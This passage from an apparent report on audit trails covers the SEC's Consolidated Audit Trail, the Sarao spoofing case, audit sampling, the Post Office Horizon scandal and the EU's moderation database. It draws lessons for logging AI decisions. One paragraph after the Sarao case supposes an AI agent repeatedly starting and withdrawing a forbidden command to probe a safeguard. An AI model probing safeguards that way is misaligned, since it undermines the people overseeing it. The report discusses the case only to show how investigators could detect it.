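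This compromise could suit logs of AI decisions, which also often contain personal data. A reviewer could find a pattern in how one user was treated without knowing who the user is, and ask for the name only if they need it to investigate further. The compromise does not fully meet Peirce's objection, because the database still tracks every customer's trades.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Some of the savings came from keeping less data and processing it later. The operator used to link each day's orders provisionally by the following evening. *Declawing The CAT* (Brady, 2025) explains that since September 2025 the operator has had to deliver only the final version, five trading days after the trade, unless a regulator asks for more. The regulatory order that made this change also cut the storage period from six years to five. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the operator to delete everything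 older than three years (SEC, 2026).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information to the agency or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system. The industry would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would also replace the current limits on firms' error rates with a duty to correct errors and to review every year the written procedures for correcting them. A firm could then comply by having good procedures, without meeting a particular standard of accuracy.

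The SEC's proposal is not yet law. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027. Some conservatives had wanted to abolish the CAT. The exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback", according to Corso's *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (2026).

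It is harder to tell whether the CAT has been worth its cost, partly because nobody can measure how much fraud it has deterred. In 2010 Adam Sussman, a market researcher, pointed out that nothing in the final crash report suggested the CAT would have let the SEC reduce the damage that day. He told The TRADE in *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* that it might have shortened the investigation from five months to a few weeks, and he doubted that this was worth $4 billion, the SEC's early estimate of the cost of building it. Similarly, an audit trail on the Therac-25 would have sped up the diagnosis without protecting the first patient. But Sussman's argument leaves out enforcement. The SEC has used CAT data in court, for instance against an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other investors' orders, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of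 market surveillance tool*.

### From pattern to intent: the Sarao case

The CAT has no field for the reason behind an order, but for some offences the reason is what makes the order illegal. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might place large sell orders, wait for other traders to take them as a sign that the price will fall, buy at the lower price and then cancel the sell orders. Blue sheets, the older records that brokers supply on request, contain only completed trades, so an investigator needs a full order log even to see this pattern of cancelled orders.

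In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, with fraud, manipulation and spoofing. According to the FBI affidavit, on the day of the flash crash he used a program to keep several large sell orders a few steps above the best available price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that they stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to be filled. The orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before Sarao cancelled them.

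Those figures from the order data are suspicious, but they don't establish Sarao's intent. Firms that continuously offer to buy and sell also cancel most of their orders, because they have to update their prices whenever the market moves. Sarao had also given regulators an innocent explanation, which was that he traded in large amounts and changed his mind quickly.

Sarao's emails made that explanation hard to believe. He had asked software developers for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. A trader who hopes to sell has no obvious use for this, since it removes the order just when a sale becomes likely. In another message he complained that other traders were hitting his "spoofs" and that this was costing him money. He wrote these messages for his own purposes before anyone charged him, so they were better evidence of his intentions than what he later told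 regulators. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a trading program for Sarao. They had the same order data and Sarao's testimony, but they had to prove that Thakkar knew what the program was for and meant to help. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other counts, and the prosecutors dropped the case. The orders were not in dispute, so a better order log would not have helped the prosecutors.

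Sarao's guilty plea did not establish that he caused the crash. He turned the program off minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and the agencies' 2010 report emphasised a mutual fund's automated sale of futures. The CAT would not have contained his orders, since it covers shares and options but not futures. Prosecutors relied on the futures exchange's data when they charged him nearly five years after the crash. If he had been trading shares under the current rules, the CAT's operator could have deleted that day's records two years before he was charged.

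The equivalent of Sarao's cancellations for an AI agent might be repeatedly starting a forbidden command and withdrawing it. The transcript may establish that sequence, but an investigator would need other evidence, such as the agent's instructions or repeated runs under changed conditions, to tell whether the agent was probing a safeguard, retrying after an error or following a badly written instruction.

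### A record as a claim

A company prepares its own accounts and may benefit if they are wrong, so financial auditors treat each entry as a claim by management that they have to test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, distinguishes several kinds of claim in its standard AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*. Two of them matter for any log. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place, and completeness means that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them.

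AS 1105 also ranks evidence by its likely reliability. It places evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside it, original documents above copies, and evidence auditors obtain directly above evidence they receive through someone else. British courts went against this ranking when they convicted Post Office branch managers based on totals from the Post Office's own Horizon system.

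An outside document may no longer be independent evidence if it reaches the auditor through the company being audited. If a bank sends a statement to the company and the company forwards it, someone at the company could have changed a number. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, an amendment requires auditors to understand where electronic information of this kind came from and how the company received it. They must also test either whether the company altered the information or the company's controls over it. The same care makes sense when an AI company passes on a cloud provider's access log.

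Companies also separate duties to make errors and fraud harder to hide. The person who approves a payment does not also make it, record it and check the bank statement. A dishonest employee then needs a colleague's help to both steal money and falsify the books. In an AI company, this principle would keep the engineers who run a model from editing or deleting its logs.

Auditors reconcile two records of the same thing by comparing them and explaining every difference. Suppose a company's books show $100,000 in its bank account and the bank's statement shows $103,000. If the company has sent a supplier a cheque for $3,000 that the supplier has not yet cashed, the cheque explains the difference. If no such cheque exists, one of the records is wrong or incomplete. A platform could similarly reconcile its log of removed posts with the deletion counts from its storage system. The comparison is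 worth little if one program writes both numbers, because a single fault could put the same error in each.

### Two directions of testing

Auditors test records in two directions. In vouching, they select an entry in the books and look for evidence that the event happened. For a recorded sale, they might look for the customer's order, the delivery note and the payment. If none of these exists, the company may have invented the sale. In tracing, they start with evidence of an event, such as a delivery note, and look for the entry in the books.

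Only tracing can find an omission, because a sample drawn from the record, however large, can't include an entry that is missing from it. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, *Audit Sampling*, an auditor looking for omitted items has to draw the sample from a source that includes them. For example, to look for debts that a company left out of its accounts, the auditor can examine payments the company made after the end of the year and check which of them settled older bills.

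In the social network example from the beginning of this report, vouching would mean choosing 100 entries from the log of removed posts and checking whether each post is gone. This would catch a false entry that the software wrote after a deletion command failed. Tracing would mean finding 100 posts that have disappeared, perhaps through users' complaints or an outside archive, and looking for each one in the log. If any have no entry, the log is incomplete.

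The choice matters even more for a log of violations, because it omits the breaches that were missed. To find them, a reviewer has to sample from all decisions, much as Meta samples from all content views to estimate prevalence.

Tracing can miss omissions, because the outside source may also be incomplete. Goods that left a warehouse without a delivery note will not appear in a sample of delivery notes. Users may not complain about posts they have forgotten. The best auditors can do is choose a source that is unlikely to have the same gaps as the record.

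### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the social network's system made 10 million decisions last year. An auditor can't read them all, so she reads a random sample of *n* and finds no violations. She wants to know how high the violation rate could still be.

If a share *p* of all decisions are violations, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is not a violation is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* decisions in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have a chance of only 5%:

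(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For a large sample this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 3,000 clean decisions, the upper limit is 0.1%, so the sample cannot rule out as many as 10,000 violations in 10 million decisions.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation she sees. AS 2315 warns that auditors may examine a document and fail to recognise what is wrong with it, and that examining every document would not prevent this. If she notices only half of the violations she sees, the chance of finding one in a sampled decision falls from *p* to *p*/2. The upper limit on *p*/2 is then 0.1%, so the upper limit on the true rate, *p*, doubles to about 0.2%, or 20,000 violations.

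| Clean decisions in the sample | Upper limit, reviewer notices all | Upper limit, reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1%, or 100,000 violations | 2%, or 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 10,000 violations | 0.2%, or 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1,000 violations | 0.02%, or 2,000 |

The limit depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1% whether there are 10 million decisions or a billion. At that rate, a billion decisions would include a million violations.

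These numbers also depend on several other assumptions. The auditor must draw from a complete list of decisions, and every decision must have the same chance of selection. If the platform chooses the sample, or if the list omits decisions from a system that crashed, the limit does not apply to the decisions left out. The entries must be true and contain enough information for her to judge them. She must also define a violation before looking at the entries, because otherwise she could reclassify an awkward case as acceptable and report no violations. If she finds one violation, the upper limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

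The figure of one half also assumes that she is equally likely to miss any violation. In practice, reviewers tend to miss particular kinds. One who can't read Tamil may miss every violation that depends on a Tamil text, however large the sample is. The platform can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by secretly mixing known violations into their work, but only for the kinds it includes.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million decisions concern posts in one small language. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate for that language is 18%, so thousands of its users could have had posts wrongly removed even though the overall result looked excellent. The auditor would need a separate sample from that language to say more.

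The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a sample this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%. Someone with good reason to expect a high rate, such as a stream of credible complaints, should remain more doubtful after a clean sample than someone without such a reason.

Sampling works best for common and fairly minor errors. To bring the upper limit on the violation rate down to one per million decisions, an auditor would need to check about 3 million decisions and find no violations. If an AI agent might do something disastrous once in a million actions, a random sample of a few thousand is almost worthless as evidence of safety. It makes more sense to review every action of the dangerous kind or to block such actions in advance.

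### Reasonable assurance

An audit opinion reflects these limits. Under the PCAOB's AS 1000, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit*, auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the standard does not express it as a percentage. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so an auditor can give a clean opinion without having examined most of the entries and while knowing of small mistakes.

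Forgery is one reason auditors do not promise more. Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, was supposed to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. In the summer of 2012 it reported that one of these accounts held more than $220 million, when the real balance was about $5 million. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, had been taking customers' money for almost 20 years and hiding the shortfall with bank statements he forged on a computer.

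The records passed inspection because Wasendorf had got around each of the safeguards. He had ordered staff to bring him the bank's statements unopened, so nobody else at the company could compare them with the books. The staff then reconciled the accounts with his forgeries, which matched. Auditors wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, as they should, but the address they had was a post office box that Wasendorf had rented. He collected the letters, filled in the balance he needed, signed for the bank and posted them back. A hash chain over Peregrine's files would have shown only that nobody had altered the forged statements after they were filed.

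The PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, AS 2310, requires auditors to control the process, including by sending requests to the outside party and receiving the answers directly. Peregrine's regulator, the National Futures Association, made a similar change in 2012, when it began to confirm balances with banks electronically. Wasendorf could not intercept those requests. He left a written confession that July, and a judge later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

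## The Post Office Horizon system: computer records treated as proof

Peregrine's auditors tried to check its balance with the bank, but Britain's Post Office accused branch managers of theft based on totals in its own accounting system, Horizon, often without outside evidence that money was missing. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Most of the accused were subpostmasters, who are self-employed and run branches under contract.

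Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In most of these cases the Post Office was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, because English law allows private prosecutions. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions that still stood. Parliament did this by category, without examining each branch's accounts, so the Act doesn't establish what happened to the money in any one branch.

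### From the counter to the archive

When a customer bought £10 of stamps with cash, the clerk chose the product on a screen. Horizon stored an entry with the product, the amount, the method of payment, the time and the clerk's user name, and added £10 to the cash that the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash and typed in the result. Horizon then made this comparison:

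shortfall = (opening cash + cash received − cash paid out) − cash counted.

Everything inside the brackets came from Horizon's entries. A shortfall could mean that cash was missing, that an entry was wrong, or that someone had miscounted, but the Post Office generally treated it as money the subpostmaster owed.

A branch could not start its next accounting period until its accounts balanced, so some subpostmasters who could neither pay nor explain a shortfall recorded cash they did not have. This was false accounting, a crime in itself. Prosecutors could also present it as an attempt to hide a theft, although an honest person frightened by a false total might make the same entry.

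Fujitsu also copied the entries from each counter into an archive. It protected the archive with checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that would reveal almost any later change. If the Post Office asked, Fujitsu could extract a branch's transactions for a chosen period and supply a witness statement with them. Subpostmasters could print some reports at the counter, but they could not order an extract.

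### One pouch of cash, four receipts

One of Horizon's defects, the Dalmellington bug, is named after a branch in Scotland. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors and Defects* (2019) dates its effects to between 2010 and 2015. It affected subpostmasters who also ran a part-time "outreach" branch in a place such as a village hall. They carried cash there in a barcoded pouch, which they registered on arrival. The screen should then have closed, but the bug could leave it open. If the user pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded the same pouch again.

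Suppose an outreach branch has £1,000 in its drawer and receives a pouch containing £5,000 (both figures are invented). The user presses Enter four times.

| | Cash actually there | Cash according to Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pouch arrives | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Added by the pouch | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | £6,000 | £21,000 |

The subpostmaster counts £6,000 and Horizon shows a shortfall of £15,000, although no money is missing. In general, if the software records the same amount, *A*, *n* times instead of once, the false shortfall is (*n* − 1)*A*.

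A checksum would not reveal this error, because the software had written all four receipts before they reached the archive. The record has integrity but, like the dose display on the Therac-25's console, it lacks fidelity to what happened.

This defect left a clue, because all four receipts carried the same barcode and the main branch had sent only one pouch. Anyone who compared the records of pouches sent and received could have found the mistake, and the Post Office could have corrected the accounts. Other defects were harder to trace. The parties in the High Court case agreed that the Callendar Square bug had affected branches from 2000 to 2006 but disputed when it stopped. The judge found that its effects lasted until 2010.

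A list of bugs isn't enough to establish that any of them caused a particular shortfall. An investigator also has to examine the branch's transactions, and the records have to be detailed enough to show the cause.

### Whose entry was it?

Prosecutors also relied on the user name attached to each entry, which could mislead them. In the original version of Horizon, Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts, and some would look as though the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

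Support staff had legitimate reasons to change data, such as repairing accounts after a computer failed, but Fujitsu did not always keep a reliable record of what they changed. In Horizon Online, which replaced the original version in 2010, some staff had privileged access to branch data. According to evidence that Fujitsu gave the High Court, until 2015 its log of this access recorded when staff logged on and off but not what they did in between. An investigator could tell from the log that someone had the opportunity to alter an account, but not whether they did.

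Horizon could also generate entries itself. In 2012 a customer at the branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, paid a phone bill of £76.09. The connection failed during the transaction, and Horizon automatically reversed the payment when it recovered. In the standard data extract the Post Office used, the subpostmaster appeared to have made the reversal. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, could tell that the system had generated it, but only from more detailed data that the extract left out. Helen Rose, a Post Office security analyst, warned in an internal 2013 report that the extract could mislead a court.

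In the Lepton case, the archive contained the necessary information, but Fujitsu left it out when choosing which fields to extract. The sum involved was small, but the case affects how far any of the standard extracts can be relied on. A user name in an extract was evidence of which account the system associated with a transaction, but it did not prove that the account's owner had carried it out.

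### Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon on 16 December 2019, in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*. He found that the original version had not been "remotely robust". Horizon Online, introduced in 2010, was somewhat better, but he still considered its robustness questionable. Only the version in use since 2017 was far more robust. He concluded that there had been a material risk of software faults causing shortfalls in branch accounts.

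The Post Office had argued that Horizon processed enormous numbers of transactions correctly, which made it unlikely that a fault had affected any given set of accounts. An invented example shows why this doesn't settle who was to blame for a shortfall. If 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts for ten years, there are 1.2 million sets of accounts. If the software creates a large false shortfall in one set out of every 10,000, there are 120 false shortfalls. The Post Office would investigate the sets with shortfalls, not a random sample. If theft and human error produced another 480 shortfalls, one in five of those it investigated would be false, even though 99.99% of accounts were free of this fault.

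Fraser also criticised the Post Office for often pursuing shortfalls without ordering an extract from the audit archive, the fullest record of what had happened at a counter. Even a full extract would not have been conclusive, because software faults and remote changes could affect entries before they reached the archive.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra began running the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Post Office auditors found a shortfall there in January 2008, and the Post Office charged her with stealing £74,609.84. She admitted false accounting but denied theft. She said she was afraid of losing the branch, so she had covered up shortfalls she could not explain.

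Her computer expert, Charles McLachlan, needed the branch's transaction records, to look for entries that made no sense, and Fujitsu's records of known faults, to learn what kinds of error Horizon could make. The defence received transaction data for about one year, less than half the time she had run the branch, and never received the full fault records. Her lawyers argued that she could not have a fair trial without proper disclosure, but judges allowed the case to continue.

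McLachlan could therefore only suggest what might have gone wrong, while Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. The trial judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence of Misra taking any money. Nobody had found camera footage of a theft, unexplained spending or stolen cash in her home. To convict her of theft, the jury had to believe that Horizon's total was right and infer that she had taken the difference. The jury convicted her in October 2010. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

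That same autumn, another fault on the High Court's list, the receipts and payments mismatch bug, was affecting branches. Most of the recorded incidents occurred between August and October 2010. The bug was in Horizon Online, so it cannot explain a shortfall that the original version had reported more than two years earlier. But the jury would have had good reason to want to know about it when the prosecution described Horizon as reliable.

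The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in April 2021. The Post Office had never shown that cash was missing. Investigators could have checked by comparing Horizon's entries with records outside the system, such as cash delivery records and the banks' records of withdrawals, and by looking for signs that Misra had received the money.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made this kind of prosecution easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had originally barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts stated in it unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

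In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had been operating correctly at the time in question. A defendant can rebut the presumption. If there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the software has to prove that it worked.

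The case for the presumption is mainly practical. In 2022 the justice minister James Cartlidge said the government had no plans to review it because it applied widely and was rebuttable, according to *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Courts hear large numbers of driving cases that depend on computer evidence, and most defendants have no reason to dispute that the equipment worked. If prosecutors had to prove this every time, they would need many more witness statements and perhaps experts. The Ministry of Justice also points out that the wording of section 69 could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts. Under that wording, a prosecutor might have to prove that a phone was working to show the jury a threatening text.

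A defendant usually needs the other side's records to rebut the presumption. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* describes how the burden in the Horizon cases fell on people who had no access to the system, while the Post Office could get information from Fujitsu. Misra could point to shortfalls she did not understand, but she needed the fault records as evidence to support her suspicion. The rule is much fairer to a defendant who can inspect the system or who has an independent record, such as a driver with dashcam footage.

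According to a summary in Solicitors Journal, Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented subpostmasters, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. If that were true, people in Misra's position could often explain what had gone wrong. But the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard evidence that the Post Office knew of faults a subpostmaster could not see.

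Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that the presumption was meant for instruments already known to be trustworthy. People can reasonably assume that an ordinary clock works because they have long experience of clocks and can easily compare one with another. A large accounting system is different because its suppliers keep changing it, and it may work for most customers but fail during an unusual sequence of steps.

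### Would the old test have helped?

Bringing back section 69 would put the burden on the party with access to the system, but it might not achieve much if courts accepted a routine assurance that the system was working. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness did not need to be a computer expert, so a store detective could give evidence that the shop's tills were working. That was sensible for tills, but by the same reasoning courts might have accepted Horizon's records on the word of a Post Office employee who had seen no problems.

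Fujitsu's witnesses continued to give such assurances after the repeal. They used standard wording, close to that of section 69, to state that the system had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the data. One witness in the Bates case made such a statement without having investigated whether it was true, and Fraser criticised Fujitsu's use of prepared wording.

The Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, gives another reason to doubt the old test in section 69. Capture ran on separate computers in branches, and subpostmasters have said that its errors also led to false accusations. Section 69 was still in force when the Post Office prosecuted people using Capture's figures, so if those convictions prove unsafe, the test did not prevent them. In March 2026 the first of these cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. Lord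 Beamish, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had at first said it held no information about Capture, and that campaigners and individuals had helped piece the details together.

A rule requiring disclosure would probably have helped Misra more than a general assurance. The Post Office would have had to give her expert a record of the known faults, the log of remote changes and an extract that separated her actions from the system's. It would also have had to say which of these did not exist. Such disclosure would cost more than a standard statement, so courts would need some way to decide which cases justify it.

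The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) proposed three levels of scrutiny, for systems ranging from simple devices to AI. The Ministry of Justice instead suggested applying any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, but not to evidence that a device had merely captured or recorded. This would cover accounting programs such as Horizon, but not photographs, emails or breathalyser readouts. The line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor reading, much as Horizon calculated its totals from what clerks typed and scanned. Breathalysers may deserve lighter treatment because people can test and calibrate them easily, but that depends on how reliable the device is, not on whether it generates or captures evidence.

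### Reform by late 2026

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice invited evidence on the presumption and promised to publish a summary of the responses. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to restore section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment but urged the minister, Baroness Levitt, to offer an alternative. That month another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of bringing the work to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

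The House of Lords debated a redrafted amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that Levitt would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He thought this might be right, but complained that it would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them.

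Arbuthnot also cited a letter from Levitt on other countries' laws. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026). Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped functioning. The comparison weakens the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, though it doesn't show that French or German courts would have caught Horizon's errors.

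The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met ten days after the debate. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026), contain no item on computer evidence, and the chair expected other court reforms to occupy the committee for some months. The Bill became law on 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026). On 9 September the Ministry's page for the call for evidence still had no summary of responses. By then Keir Starmer's government, which had asked for the evidence, had left office, and the presumption apparently still applied.

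## The EU's public database of content moderation decisions

Seema Misra's lawyers had to ask for the records behind the accusation against her, and they never received all of them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a user's post should explain why without being asked. It must also send a version of that explanation to a public database, which anyone can download for free. Researchers have used the database to examine hundreds of millions of moderation decisions and found that many of the records are vague and that some are very unlikely to be true.

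### What platforms must tell users and the public

Article 17 of the DSA requires a company that hosts users' content to give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their post or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms of service. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, suspending an account and stopping payments to the user.

The statement must describe the restriction, including where it applies and for how long, the facts the company relied on and any use of automation. It must name the law or term in question, explain why the content falls under it and tell the user how to contest the decision. Statements must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the Act gives no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail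 is enough.

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their statements to a database run by the European Commission, without undue delay and without personal data. The database opened on 25 September 2023 for the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The duty extended to other online platforms in February 2024.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, compared the database's format with Article 17 and found that it lacks a field for how to contest a decision. Platforms should still give users this information directly, but someone who reads only the public record cannot check whether they do.

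The database grew very quickly. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted 1.49 billion statements in its first 100 days. Google Shopping filed 68% of them, and Zalando, a fashion retailer, filed only nine statements. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed another 1.58 billion, which eight social networks filed for March to October 2024. Together, these counts put the total above 3 billion by the end of that October, and they exclude January and February 2024 and filings by shops and app stores after the first 100 days.

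### The war-film picture as a database entry

The Commission last updated the format on 1 July 2025, according to *Record Sufficiency*, and it now has 35 fields. Suppose the imaginary social network from the beginning of this report filed a statement about the film still it removed. The main fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The social network | The database adds the name to each published statement |
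| Restriction | Content removed | Other options include disabling, demoting or labelling the content |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms of service | The alternative is illegal content |
| Rule | Violence policy, clause 2 | Free text naming the law or term |
| Explanation | "The picture breaks our violence policy" | Free text on why the content falls under the rule |
| Category | Violence | One value from a fixed list |
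| Keyword | Blank | Optional detail within the category |
| Content type | Image | One or more values, such as text or video |
| Content language | Blank | Optional |
| Date posted | 2 March 2026 | Shows how old the content was |
| Date of restriction | 3 March 2026 | Gives the day but not the time |
| Territory | European Economic Area | Countries where the restriction applies |
| Source | Platform's own initiative | The alternative is a notice from someone else |
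| Facts | "We found this picture in our own checks" | Required free text on what the platform relied on |
| Automated detection | Yes | Whether software found this item |
| Automated decision | Fully automated | Not, partially or fully automated |

The public entry shows that software removed the picture. Its format leaves out the score, the threshold and the model version, so a reader cannot tell how close the decision was or which software made it.

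The last two fields have caused the most trouble. The detection field records, yes or no, whether software identified the item. For the decision field, the Commission's guidance defines "fully automated" as meaning the entire decision process took place without human intervention, but Trujillo and colleagues found no definition of the decision process itself. In the example, no reviewer looked at the picture, so "fully automated" seems right. But if employees check a sample of the software's decisions every week, the platform might argue that people are involved in the process and choose "partially automated".

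The list of categories has changed since the database opened. It originally had 14, including "pornography or sexualised content" and "scope of platform service", a mixed group that included nudity, age limits and forbidden goods. The 17 categories that Ranucci and colleagues worked with in 2026 include neither. The nearest equivalent is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", whose keywords include nudity and adult sexual material. Anyone who compares the counts for 2024 and 2026 could mistake this relabelling for a change in what platforms removed.

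### What platforms write in the fields

Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements that 16 large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. The platforms gave their own terms of service as the ground in 99.8% of them and illegality in 0.2%, so the database is mostly a record of companies enforcing their own rules. Relying on the terms is lawful, and it is easier for a platform than working out which country's law applies. Ranucci and colleagues treat the 99.8% as the share of statements in a catch-all category, but it measures the ground of the decision, which is a different field in the database.

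The required field for the facts can hold up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping filled it with the same standard text in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted after its own investigation. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time it relied on them. A user who received nothing more could not tell which part of a post was the problem, and so would find it hard to argue that the platform had made a mistake.

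The format allows more detail. AliExpress, an online marketplace, told some sellers that they had chosen the wrong brand name for a product or that their product looked too much like another company's logo. But most of its explanations were in Chinese, which makes them less useful to European regulators.

*Record Sufficiency* examined a much smaller sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. These proportions are rough because a language model coded the statements, with the author checking its work, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. One platform had entered "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another stated that the team making the decision did not know when the content was posted, and that it had copied in the date of the decision so that the upload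 would work.

Both of these statements will pass an automated check that tests only whether each field is filled. The second is unusual because the platform admitted that the date was false. Without that admission, nothing in the record would have shown the error.

### The contradictions over automation

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports with total figures for their moderation, including how much of it software does. Trujillo and colleagues compared these reports with the database for the eight largest social networks in the EU. They used all 353.12 million statements that the eight filed in the first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. For several platforms, the two sources gave incompatible accounts of automation:

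| Platform | Statements in the database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automated detection and no automated decisions | Software took 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | Software removed 94% of the content taken down |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | Software removed 98% of the content taken down |
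| TikTok | Software removed 95% of content other than adverts | Software removed 45% of content other than adverts |

The periods do not match exactly, so some of the differences could be real changes in practice. This is unlikely for X, which would have had to stop using automation altogether just as the database opened. Its report covered 54 days up to 20 October 2023, nearly half of them after the database opened. X took about 2 million actions against accounts in that period, and by its own percentage almost 1.5 million of them were automated.

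Other entries from X are also hard to believe. X reported that it had acted on every item on the day it was posted, using only human moderators. It classified 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, although the most common content violations in its transparency report were violent speech and harassment. It also filed only 466,000 statements in 100 days, while its transparency report listed over 2 million actions in 54 days. Most of those actions were against accounts for spam and manipulation, which X may have counted differently in the database and the report.

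For Facebook and Instagram, the disagreement may come from terminology. Their owner, Meta, wrote in its reports that its technology usually detects and removes content automatically, but in the database it marked the great majority of decisions on both platforms as partially automated. The two sources roughly agree if partially and fully automated decisions are counted together. Meta may have chosen "partially" because its employees check how accurate the software is. Trujillo and colleagues argue that a decision is still fully automated if nobody looked at the particular post, and they suggest that the Commission define the term this way.

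If two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they use the same word differently, but the contradiction doesn't show which one to believe. X may have left automation out of its database entries, or it may have exaggerated its use of automation in its report to appear technically capable. The table doesn't provide a general rule either, because Meta's database entries showed less automation than its reports and TikTok's showed more.

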